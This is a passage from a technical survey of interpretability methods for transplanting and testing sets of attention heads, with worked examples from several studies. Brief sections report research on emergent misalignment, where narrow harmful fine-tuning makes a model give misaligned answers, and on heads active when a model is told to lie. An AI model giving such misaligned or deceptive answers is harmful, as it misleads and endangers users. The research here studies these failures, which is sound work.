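The headline figures leave out the evaluations needed to choose a setting. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 subsets at each of three ablation rates, then keeping the setting whose heads reduce performance most when ablated. With new subsets each time, this takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the 1,024 needed to test every head once. The method saves evaluations only if a setting chosen for one task works for the next, and the best settings in their six models varied by both task and model.

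Sequential patching is slow. One token position took about 30 seconds on a single GPU, even in a model with half a billion parameters. At that speed, a 50-token chain of reasoning takes about 25 minutes, and 32 such chains take about 13 hours.

A less obvious weakness of greedy search is that it can miss heads whose effects appear only when several are removed together. In the eight-head example, it first removes A or B, for a drop of 2, and then H, for a drop of 0.3. After that, removing any one of the remaining heads changes nothing, so the next choice is arbitrary. If that choice happens to be E, F or G, the other two then show an effect, but otherwise they don't. Removing random subsets avoids this problem if the ablation rate is high enough for the right heads to be removed together.

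## Transplanting heads between prompts, checkpoints and models

Most of the searches described so far test a set of heads by removing it. In a transplant, researchers instead move the set into a run that lacks the behaviour and measure how much of the behaviour appears. They move the whole set at once, so heads that do nothing alone can still show an effect together.

### Activations and parameters

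A head's output depends on its weights, $\theta$, and on the residual stream it reads, $s$. Write the output as $f(\theta, s)$, with the subscript $D$ for the donor and $R$ for the recipient. The recipient's head normally writes $f(\theta_R, s_R)$, and there are three ways to replace that:

| Replacement | Name | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| $f(\theta_D, s_D)$ | Activation transplant, or graft | Whether the donor head's finished output is enough |
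| $f(\theta_D, s_R)$ | Parameter transplant | Whether the donor head's weights work on the recipient's own inputs |
| $f(\theta_R, s_D)$ | Changed inputs only | Whether the recipient's weights would do the job if the head read what the donor's head reads |

In denoising, the simplest activation transplant, the donor and recipient are the same model and only the prompt differs. In other transplants, the donor can be a later checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) or a model with different fine-tuning.

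A parameter transplant also tries to restore a missing behaviour, but the recipient calculates the head's output anew for every prompt and position instead of using a fixed one. The head must extract the information it uses from the recipient's residual stream, so the transplant tests what the head has learned. A parameter transplant between two prompts in the same model would do nothing, because the weights are already the same.

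### The procedure and the recovered fraction

The steps are the same for both kinds:

1. Choose a donor that shows the behaviour and a recipient that doesn't, and keep everything else as similar as possible.
2. Select the heads on separate prompts, then freeze the set.
3. Copy the outputs or weights of the whole set and run the recipient on new prompts.
4. Calculate how much of the gap between recipient and donor the transplant closes.
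5. Repeat the test with control donors and with matched random sets.

For a metric $M$, the recovered fraction is:

$$\frac{M(\text{recipient with transplant}) - M(\text{recipient})}{M(\text{donor}) - M(\text{recipient})}$$

A value of 0 means no change, 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the recipient moved away from the donor. Some studies divide by a different quantity, such as the effect of transplanting the whole residual stream, so comparing fractions between studies is risky without checking their denominators.

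A high fraction shows that the set is sufficient in that recipient, given the recipient's other components, but not that the donor needs the set. In the eight-head example, restoring C alone recovers the full output that C and D share, although D could produce it too. The fraction can also be high when the set is missing a weak head, since a set without H still recovers 6.0 of the 6.3, or 95%.

A low fraction may mean that the set is missing a head that works with one of the others, as when E is transplanted without F or G. It may also mean that later layers in the recipient can't use the output, or that a transplanted head doesn't receive its usual inputs.

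### Giving a prompt the rule without the examples

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* transplanted head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. Each example was a sequence of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeated either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, followed the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example and about 99% after ten.

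An earlier study had sorted the heads for this task into three groups. Abstraction heads turn tokens into variables, induction heads work out which variable comes next, and retrieval heads find the token it stands for. The new study used single-head patching to identify members of each group in Gemma, then transplanted whole groups. The table gives accuracy on the ABA rule over 200 prompts:

| Heads transplanted | One example | No examples |
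|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| Induction heads | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| Induction heads, donor with different tokens | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Retrieval heads | 67.0% | 17.5% |
| All groups | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Random heads from outside the circuit | 9.0% | 0.5% |

The full transplant closed about 86% of the gap with one example and 56% with none. The abstraction heads act on the examples, so the transplant without examples used only seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads, out of the model's 208. The same two-token prompt produced A when the donor followed ABA and B when it followed ABB, so the rule must have come from the donor.

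Retrieval heads could have raised accuracy by copying the donor's answer. The donor and recipient ended with the same two tokens and followed the same rule, so they had the same answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* argues against this explanation because retrieval heads alone recovered less than all the groups together, and because pure answer copying should have reached 99%. But a partial copy of the answer would also fall short of 99%. In Llama 3.1-8B with no examples, retrieval heads alone raised accuracy from 2.5% to 48.0%, more than induction heads did (35.5%).

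The donors with different tokens provide much better evidence because they follow the same rule but contain none of the recipient's tokens, so they can't supply its answer. In Gemma, their induction heads produced 69% of the matching donor's improvement when the recipient had one example, and 73% when it had none. In Llama with one example, both kinds of donor raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.0%. The study ran this control only for induction heads, so Gemma's 23% is the clearest evidence of a rule moving into a prompt with no examples, and some of the 56% may come from copied answers.

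A transplant can shift accuracy for reasons unrelated to the rule. With one example, transplanting random heads lowered Gemma's ABA accuracy by 7.5 points and raised Llama's by 7. Gains should therefore be measured against the random sets as well as the untouched model.

The transplanted signal also needs later heads to read it. When the study added a function vector (a sum of averaged head outputs) to Gemma's residual stream, accuracy on prompts without examples rose to 86%. When it also zeroed the retrieval heads, the same vector raised accuracy to only 13%. In a recipient without working retrieval heads, the right signal would therefore have looked almost useless.

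### Separating the answer from the information behind it

A more careful choice of prompts can make the donor's answer and the donor's reasoning predict different outputs. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, did this for questions that take two steps. Suppose the donor prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, then asks where the ball is. The recipient prompt asks about something else and has its own list of facts, in which Alice is in the garden. The fact about Alice is in row 14 of the donor's list, while row 14 of the recipient's list puts Bob in the kitchen. Carol is in the hall. (The main experiments used letter codes and numbers in place of names and rooms.)

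After the transplant, the recipient's output shows what has moved:

- "Office" means that the donor supplied its finished answer.
- "Garden" means that it supplied the name Alice, which the recipient looked up in its own facts.
- "Kitchen" means that it supplied a row number.
- "Hall" fits none of these and serves as a baseline.

The name's effect is measured as the change in the logit for "garden" minus the change for "hall". Subtracting the change for "hall" removes any rise or fall shared by the logits of all the places.

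Kale and colleagues studied hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with recurrent layers that summarise earlier tokens in a running memory. They first transplanted the whole residual stream at the last token, just before the attention layer that turns the name into a place. In one version of the test on Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter hybrid, this raised the predicted answer's logit by 1.48 relative to the average of two rival answers.

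To test which heads in that layer were responsible, they recorded how the transplant changed each head's output, then added the changes for only eight heads to an untouched recipient. They had chosen these eight by patching on separate examples. In a second test, they kept the full transplant but held every head in the layer at its normal output.

| Model | Effect from the eight heads alone | Effect left with all the layer's heads held |
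|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | About 100% | About 0% |
| Granite-H | 69–75% | About 0% |
| Nano | 93–96% | 36–39% |

In all three models, the eight heads beat every random set of eight that the researchers tried. Granite-H spreads the work over more heads. Part of the effect survives in Nano because a later attention layer can repeat the lookup. The percentages are relative to the full transplant, so 100% means that the eight heads did as much as moving the whole stream, not that the recipient always gave the predicted answer.

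An ordinary activation transplant would have failed on these heads. When Kale and colleagues kept the transplanted stream but replaced the heads' outputs with those from the donor prompt, most of the effect disappeared. In the example, those outputs would contain "office", the result of looking up Alice in the donor's facts. The heads carry out the lookup, so they have to run on the recipient's facts. A failed activation transplant can therefore mean that researchers copied the result of a computation when they needed to copy its input.

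### Heads that cause an early mistake

Checkpoints from the same training run make good donors and recipients because they share an architecture and a starting point. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used them in *Copying Before Suppression* to study how Pythia models learn IOI. Early in training, these models temporarily favour the wrong name. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, with an average logit difference of −0.753. By the end of training, the difference was +3.790.

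The model's general text prediction kept improving throughout this period, so the reversal is specific to the task. However, the reversal is a preference between two unlikely next words. At the lowest point (the "floor"), the model's top prediction was neither name on 98.67% of prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some heads had learned to copy the repeated name before any head had learned to suppress it. They looked for the copying heads in stages:

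1. Replace each head alone on a selection set. Keep it if this raises both the probability of the correct name and the "three-name margin", which is the correct name's logit minus the higher of two others: the repeated name's and an unrelated name's.
2. Rank the remaining heads on a separate validation set and freeze the list.
3. Split the remaining names and templates into two groups, one for calculating replacement values and one for the final test.

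Step 1 uses only the sign of each effect, so it lets through weak heads but also some that do nothing. A head with no true effect has a 25% to 50% chance of passing, depending on how closely the two measures agree. The joint test of the frozen set therefore matters much more than any single head's inclusion. The set had 21 of 144 heads in Pythia-160M, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model. A separately trained 160M model, with more frequent checkpoints, had 12.

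For the joint test, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output at the last token with a "control mean", the head's average output over prompts in which no name repeats. Averaging over many names makes the replacement unlikely to introduce any one competing name.

This shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, the researchers replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, using vectors from a prompt with a different name there. The recipient prompt's text stayed the same. The heads' support should move to the substituted name if they carry the name itself, but not if they only respond to repetition.

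| Model at its floor | Heads | Control mean: change in logit difference | Value swap: repeated name's logit | Value swap: substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 21 | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| 410M | 17 | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | 22 | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 |
| 160M, trained separately | 12 | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 |

The value swap gives the clearer result. Support moved to the new name in every model, which is hard to explain unless the heads carry name identity. The control-mean effects are smaller, at less than 0.04 per head even in the 160M model. Their 95% confidence intervals for the logit difference are above zero in all four models, but those for the stricter three-name margin are above zero only in the official 160M and 410M models. These intervals account for shared templates, but each model had only three or four groups of templates to resample.

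Dahiya and Blondin also compared the selected heads in the two 160M models with 200 control sets from the same layers, matched on six features, including attention to each name, output size and how strongly the head writes the repeated name. In the official model, the selected set improved the logit difference by 1.092 on this test's prompts, while the controls ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. The result is much less convincing in the separately trained model, where the selected set improved the logit difference by 0.319 and the best control improved it by 0.316.

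The official model's lead is large, but the matching may be loose. Each layer has only 12 heads, and up to four of them were in the selected set, which left as few as eight alternatives.

The effect of the same heads also changes during training. When the researchers repeated the control-mean test at later checkpoints, replacing the heads helped less and no longer helped consistently. In another test, on the official 160M model, the heads eventually became helpful. The label given to a fixed set of heads at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the finished model.

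### Moving one mature head into an early model

The second part of the explanation is that suppression develops later. To find the main suppressing head, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head in the finished model with its own average and chose the one whose replacement did the most damage. In Pythia-160M this was L8H9, not one of the 21 copying heads. The share of its attention at the last token that goes to the second mention of the repeated name is less than 1% at the floor and 93% at the end of training.

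They then copied the mature head's query, key, value and output matrices, along with its own biases, into the same position in the floor model. Everything else stayed in its early state.

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | With the mature head | End of training | Gap closed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 31.7% to 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 29.3% to 89.3% |
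| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 36.3% to 81.0% |

Transplanting one head reversed the average preference in all three models. The fraction of the gap it closed depends heavily on the metric. In the 160M model, the transplant closed 35.3% of the gap in logit difference but at least 54% of the gap in accuracy, because accuracy stops rising once the correct name is ahead.

For comparison, the researchers transplanted a random bundle of eight mature heads. It closed −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap in the three models. The bundle had more heads than the treatment, which favours the control, but it was a single draw. It also excluded the 20 heads that contribute most directly to the correct name, which makes it a weaker control. Many random single heads from the same layer would have been a stricter comparison.

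An activation graft, which inserts the mature head's output into the floor model, raised the logit difference by 0.583 in the 160M model and 0.752 in the 410M model. This closed about 13% and 20% of the gap, roughly a third of what the parameter transplant achieved. Grafting a control head with a similar output size changed the logit difference by +0.013 and −0.351. The graft and the transplant both support the same head, but the difference in the size of their effects shows that a head's output and its weights are not interchangeable.

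Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the early head isn't just a scaled-down version of the mature one. Training had to change where the head attends and what it outputs.

In the 410M model, transplanting the mature weights of the suppressing head alone recovered 67.9% of the gap. Adding those of the eight heads that most strongly write the correct name raised this to 88.1%, an average of about 2.5 percentage points per head. A ranking that stopped at the suppressing head would have missed this gain. Adding eight random heads instead would be a useful check on whether the gain is specific to the heads chosen.

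### Swapping heads between fine-tuned models

When copies of one base model are fine-tuned on different data, heads in the same position may or may not learn to do the same thing. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

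For each copy, they found the direction in the residual stream that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then patched each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far the stream at layer 23 moved in that direction. Three heads, L18H3, L21H1 and L21H4, were among the five highest-scoring in every copy.

Replacing all five heads' outputs with the base model's reduced misaligned answers in every copy:

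| Fine-tuning data | Unchanged | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random column averages ten random sets of heads, matched by layer to the selected heads. Every random set left more misaligned answers than the selected heads did. Each figure for the unchanged and selected conditions comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

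To compare the three shared heads, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted their outputs from one fine-tuned copy (the donor) into another (the target). They measured $S$, the target's average log-probability per token for a fixed misaligned answer minus that for an aligned answer. The recovery ratio was:

$$\frac{S(\text{donor's heads}) - S(\text{base heads})}{S(\text{target's own heads}) - S(\text{base heads})}$$

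A ratio of 1 means that the donor's heads have the same effect as the target's own heads. The ratio doesn't measure how much of the misalignment these heads explain, because its denominator is the effect of the target's own heads.

The researchers calculated a ratio for each prompt and averaged them. The last column instead divides the average numerator by the average denominator, using their published averages:

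| Donor and target | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Medical to finance | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Medical to sports | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Finance to medical | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Finance to sports | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Sports to medical | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| Sports to finance | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The largest difference is in the transfer from sports to medical, and it comes from small denominators. On one prompt, the medical model's own heads changed $S$ by only about 0.02, and the ratio was 2.73 for the sports donor and 0.11 for the finance donor. With a denominator that small, an error of 0.01 in the numerator changes the ratio by 0.5. Haseeb and Tahir excluded prompts with a denominator of 0.01 or less, but some of the remaining ratios are still very unstable.

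Averaging ratios can also hide a change of sign. On another prompt, the three heads made all three models less favourable to the misaligned answer. A donor with the same effect still got a positive ratio, so it raised the average recovery. With weak heads, it is safer to report the raw changes first, then divide the averages and calculate a confidence interval by resampling prompts. When the total effect is tiny, it may be better to give no ratio. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* omitted the ratio for Qwen 3-4B because the induction heads had raised accuracy by only about 7 points from a baseline of zero.

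The raw results suggest that the shared heads are partly interchangeable, since all six transfers moved $S$ in the same direction as the target's own heads on every eligible prompt. But Haseeb and Tahir report no control with random head sets for this test. They had also fine-tuned a copy on harmless medical advice, which would have made a good control donor. Without such controls, part of the recovery could come from changes that any fine-tuning on advice would produce. The transfer also used fixed answers, so it doesn't show that the transplanted heads would make a model write misaligned answers.

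### Transplanting where heads look

Researchers can transplant part of a head's computation. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) copied heads' attention weights but left their values unchanged, which tests where heads attend separately from what information they take from those positions.

The models had to match a marked point in one image to one of four points in another, which might show a different object of the same type. Qwen3-VL-8B got about 44% of these questions right. Fine-tuning with small adapters (trainable additions to the weights) in every layer raised its accuracy by 34.8 percentage points.

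Using synthetic shapes, Zhang had already selected 32 heads that let the second image attend to the first. The transplant copied these heads' attention weights from the fully fine-tuned model into the base model. Over three training runs, this recovered 35%, 47% and 51% of the gain. In InternVL3.5-8B, 16 selected heads recovered 28%, 30% and 21%. Five random sets from the same layers recovered between −4% and 7%.

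The reverse transplant had much less effect. Putting the base model's attention weights back into the fine-tuned model removed only 13% to 17% of the gain in Qwen and 2% to 5% in InternVL. The heads' new attention is therefore enough to produce a sizeable part of the improvement, but an ablation alone would have made it look unimportant because the fine-tuned models can achieve most of the improvement in other ways.

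Zhang then separated changes in the heads' weights from changes in their inputs. In Qwen, attention patterns calculated from the base model's weights and the fine-tuned model's inputs recovered 28% of the gain. Patterns calculated from the fine-tuned weights and the base model's inputs recovered only 4%, with a confidence interval that reached zero. Most of the useful change had therefore happened before the signal reached these heads. Transplanting these heads' parameters would probably have failed, even though their attention carries much of the improvement.

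The random sets were imperfect controls because they sent only 32% to 47% as much attention between the images as the selected heads. Zhang therefore built three more sets, matching them head by head to the selected heads on the amount of this attention. These sets served as controls for two other tests, ablation and training.

To ablate the selected heads, Zhang spread their attention evenly over the first image. Qwen's accuracy fell by 17.2 points on synthetic shapes and 32.2 on photographs of the same scene. No random or attention-matched set of heads lowered either score by more than 3.6 points. But on the harder task with different objects, ablating the selected heads lowered the base model's accuracy by only 2.2 points. A search that relied on ablating heads in the base model on that task would probably have missed them.

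Training distinguished the heads less clearly. Fine-tuning only the queries and keys of the selected heads raised Qwen's accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%, compared with 67.9% for attention-matched heads and 67.7% for random heads. Almost any group could learn most of the task, so improvement after training a set of heads is weak evidence that the original model used that set.

The improvement from this targeted training was also spread across the selected heads. Turning off the adapters on a random half of these heads in Qwen lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 9.4 points. Turning them off on the half with the highest selection scores lowered it by 6.0 points, so the highest-scoring heads were not a dominant group.

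### When the donor and recipient do not match

A transplant assumes that the recipient can interpret what it receives. The simplest mistake is to copy at the wrong point. The usual point, just before the output projection, is safe within one model because the same matrix will process the donor's $z_h$. Between two models, the recipient's matrix might turn it into something else. It is safer to calculate each head's projected output with its own matrix, then add the difference to the recipient's stream:

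$$W_O^{D} z_h^{D} - W_O^{R} z_h^{R}$$

Here $W_O$ is only the part of the matrix that belongs to head $h$. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted projected outputs in this way, so their transplants included the change fine-tuning had made to the matrix.

A parameter transplant copies a head's weights intact, but the recipient's inputs may not suit them. The mature suppressing head in Pythia-160M depends partly on information from the model's first MLP layer. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced that layer's output with its output from a prompt with no repeated name, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of this influence went directly from the MLP to the head, so layers in between must pass it on. If those layers are immature in the recipient, even a head that works well will recover only part of the gap.

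A transplant can also push the recipient into an unnatural state. One check is to compare the size of the residual stream with its normal range. In Zhang's transplants, 1% to 5% of items fell outside that range, compared with 2% for the untouched model. In one test on synthetic shapes, completely blocking the same heads' attention pushed about half of the items outside it. An abnormal size is a clear warning, but the state can still be unnatural when the size is normal.

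Models trained from different starting points may represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream. Suppose we rotate the output of every matrix that writes to a model's stream, then undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. Apart from some details of normalisation, the model behaves exactly as before, but its head outputs would be meaningless if transplanted into the original model. Two separately trained models can differ in this way and many others, even if their streams have the same number of dimensions.

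Head labels don't carry over between separately trained models either. Dahiya and Blondin found that the main suppressing head was L10H10 in one copy of GPT-2 small and L10H7 in another, separately trained copy. Transplanting L10H10 between them would test two heads with different functions, so the successful transplants in this section stay within one model, one training run or a family of fine-tuned copies.

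Researchers could try to learn a map from one model's residual stream to another's. But a flexible map might learn to supply the answer itself, so it would need controls, such as fitting the same kind of map to random heads and testing both maps on tasks not used for fitting.

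## Testing the set before claiming that it carries the signal

Every search described so far returns a set of heads, even if no small set does the task. A successful transplant is good evidence, but it shows only that the set can produce the behaviour in one recipient. Before claiming that the set carries the signal, researchers should fix its members and run five tests on prompts that were not used to select them.

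| Test | Question | False pass | False failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: ablate the set | Does the behaviour suffer without these heads? | The ablation disrupts the model in general | Other components make up for the loss |
| Sufficiency: keep or restore only the set | Can these heads produce the behaviour? | The restored outputs contain the answer itself | The test also removes heads that every task needs |
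| Minimality: drop each head and each pair | Does every head in the set contribute? | An irrelevant head passes by chance | Another head covers for the one that was dropped |
| Specificity: repeat on other tasks | Do the heads matter for this behaviour in particular? | The control tasks or metric can't register the damage | A control task uses the same step |
| Stability: new prompts, seeds and donors | Would a repeat of the search give the same result? | Every run shares the same flaw | Borderline or interchangeable heads swap places |

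### Necessity and self-repair

The damage from ablating a set depends on how the rest of the model responds. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied cases where later components offset part of the loss, which they call self-repair. If $\mathrm{DE}_h$ is the direct effect of head $h$ on the correct token's logit, then:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$$

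Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Removing that contribution should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair makes up the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, with outputs from unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head.

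Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to $S'$ and all the logits grow. If nothing else responds:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$$

With a correct logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. Normalisation offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Some neurons also cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less once the head is removed.

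They argue that circuit searches can still work, because the most important heads stand out even if self-repair hides a large fraction of their effects. This is less reassuring for weak heads. In IOI, a 2% change in scaling would raise the logit difference of 3.56 by 0.07, which is enough to hide a head with a true effect of 0.05.

Gong and colleagues measured how much damage self-repair hides in IOI. Ablating the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28. It fell by a further 0.57 when the researchers also held the eight documented backup heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The ordinary ablation therefore showed only about a third of the 0.85 total drop. When the researchers fixed the normalisation at its original values, the backup heads' effects still grew about 80% as much, so normalisation was not the main cause of that growth.

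The backup heads' response was also specific to the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their effects grew after the Name Movers were ablated, and a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. They then ablated 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the Name Movers by depth and by how much damage the ablation did. After those ablations, the backup heads outranked other heads only 40% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

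Self-repair can also change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on IOI and found that self-repair for the Name Mover head L9H9 grew steadily before an abrupt shift. A head can therefore look less necessary in a later checkpoint even if its own output hasn't weakened.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain self-repair differently. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less when an ablation weakens it, rather than switching on after the ablation.

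The researchers tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect. The researchers set these neurons to several values between their values on a true statement and on a matching false one. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three settings predicted the responses at two new settings well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91). In IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all opposing the signal.

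This fits the earlier finding that L10H7 suppresses less when the Name Movers are removed, but the other three IOI heads show that it may not explain every case. Under either explanation, ablation understates what the heads normally contribute.

The theory of Ahmad and colleagues also shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Setting it to 2.5 in both cases removes the difference. Zero is on the same side of 2.5 as the false value but five times as far away, so setting the neuron to 0 sends a strong "false" signal instead of removing the information.

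Two measurements of necessity are useful. The drop in task performance when the set is ablated and the rest of the model can respond shows whether the model depends on the set. The drop when later heads and normalisation are held at their normal values shows how much the set contributes directly in the intact model. A small first drop and a large second one suggest self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablation.

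### Sufficiency

To test whether the set is sufficient, researchers can ablate every head outside it on a clean prompt, or restore only the set on a corrupted one. The first test is harsher because it also removes heads that most tasks rely on. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, zeroing L1H29 alone ruins maths, so any set without it would probably fail. Restoring the set avoids this problem but, like transplants between prompts, needs controls for copied answers.

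A set can also match the model's normal performance but respond differently when heads are removed. Gong and colleagues measured this as the difference between how much removing the Name Movers affects the whole model and how much it affects the circuit alone. The difference was 0.47 for an IOI circuit without backup heads. Adding the eight heads whose effects had grown most reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

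A simpler rule, which added the heads with the largest effects after the Name Movers were removed, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But knocking out those heads changed the model's output quite differently from knocking out the documented backups. Even the heads chosen by growth were not a close match. Knocking them out gave a logit difference 0.99 away from that of the documented backups, compared with 1.24 for random heads. So a good score on one measure of completeness doesn't show that the set contains the right heads.

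### Reading the effect against the number of heads

Repeating the test with sets of different sizes shows whether the result depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representations in Motion* for heads involved in lying. (This is a different team from the one that separated task recognition from task learning.) They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were true, instructing it either to be honest or to lie. They then patched heads' average outputs from the lying prompts into the honest runs.

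Most individual heads had little or no effect, and the strongest were in layers 13 to 15. The researchers patched the top 1 to 30 heads together and compared them with equal numbers of random heads. A few top heads produced most of the effect on the answer, while the random heads produced almost none.

A curve that rises steeply and then levels off, like this one, suggests a concentrated signal. A long, steady climb suggests many small contributions, and a late jump suggests heads that work together or replace one another. As with single-head scores, the ranking and the curve should come from different prompts.

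Yang and colleagues matched the random sets to the selected set by size. If they drew the heads evenly from all 32 layers, a random set of 30 would include only about three from layers 13 to 15. A stricter control would also match the number of heads from each layer. Plotting the range of the random sets' results as well as their average also helps, because a few random sets may do as well as the selected one.

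A flat stretch doesn't prove that the set is complete. The table shows the curve for the eight-head example, adding heads in order of their noising scores and breaking ties alphabetically:

| Number of heads | Head added | Drop from ablating them | Average drop for random sets | Output from restoring only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | H | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
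| 4 | C | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | D | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 6 | E | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | F | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | G | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The ablation curve barely changes between one head and four, so a researcher might stop there and miss 4.0 of the 6.3. At four heads, ablating the ranked set does less damage than ablating a random set does on average, because the ranked set includes C without D and none of E, F and G. Random sets rarely do this much damage in a real model, where most heads contribute little to any one task. Still, if the ranked set's curve falls back towards the random one, the ranking may be missing heads that work together.

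### Minimality and specificity

A minimality test removes each head from the set, then each pair, and measures how much performance falls. For ten heads, this takes 55 tests. If none of the heads mattered, about three tests would still show a significant drop at the 5% level by chance.

Removing heads in pairs is necessary to detect redundancy, such as that between C and D in the eight-head example, but it would still miss a group of three in which any one head is enough. Whether a redundant head belongs in the set depends on the claim. The smallest working set includes only one of C and D, while a full list of the heads that can carry the signal includes both.

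Philip Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tested all 31 combinations of heads within sets of five. It used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 25 prompts each for arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, and factual recall as a control. Quirke chose the heads by zeroing each one and scoring it by its drop on the target task minus the largest drop on any other task.

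The five-head arithmetic sets behaved differently in Qwen and Llama. In Qwen, ablating the whole set lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 0.364 nats, and ablating L23H12 alone lowered it by 0.258. Ablating only the other four heads did not reduce the number of correct answers. In Llama, ablating any single head in the set lowered the log-probability by at most 0.042 nats, but ablating all five lowered it by 0.166, close to the sum of their separate effects, 0.184. The Llama result looks like a weak signal shared among several heads, although 25 prompts is a small sample for effects of this size.

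The Llama set also appears specific, because ablating it lowered the log-probability on the worst-affected other task by only 0.005. Overall, 13 of the 18 model-task combinations, including those for factual recall, gave a clearly selective set. Mistral's arithmetic set was one of the exceptions. Ablating it lowered the log-probability by 0.951 on arithmetic and by 0.953 on another task. Most of this damage came from L0H29, a head in the first layer, so someone who tested only necessity would have mistaken a generally important head for an arithmetic head.

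The metric can also change the result. Measured by log-probability, Qwen's arithmetic set seemed selective, with a drop of 0.364 on arithmetic and at most 0.051 on other tasks. But when Quirke had the model write out its answers, removing L23H12 lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by 10 points on the control questions, mostly those about clock times. The drop on the control questions may not reflect general damage, since adding hours might use some of the same steps as adding numbers. A factual recall task of similar difficulty would better test for general damage, while the clock questions help show how broad the shared step is.

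### Stability

The noise in individual scores carries through to the circuits that a search returns. In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits after several kinds of change to the data, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the circuit and the whole model gave different answers:

| Change | Average overlap | Disagreement with the model |
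|---|---|---|
| Redrawing prompts from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating a new dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording even though individual connections vary with the sample. But each redrawn dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, which adds noise. The paraphrasing row also leaves out one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement, so the averages are not fully comparable.

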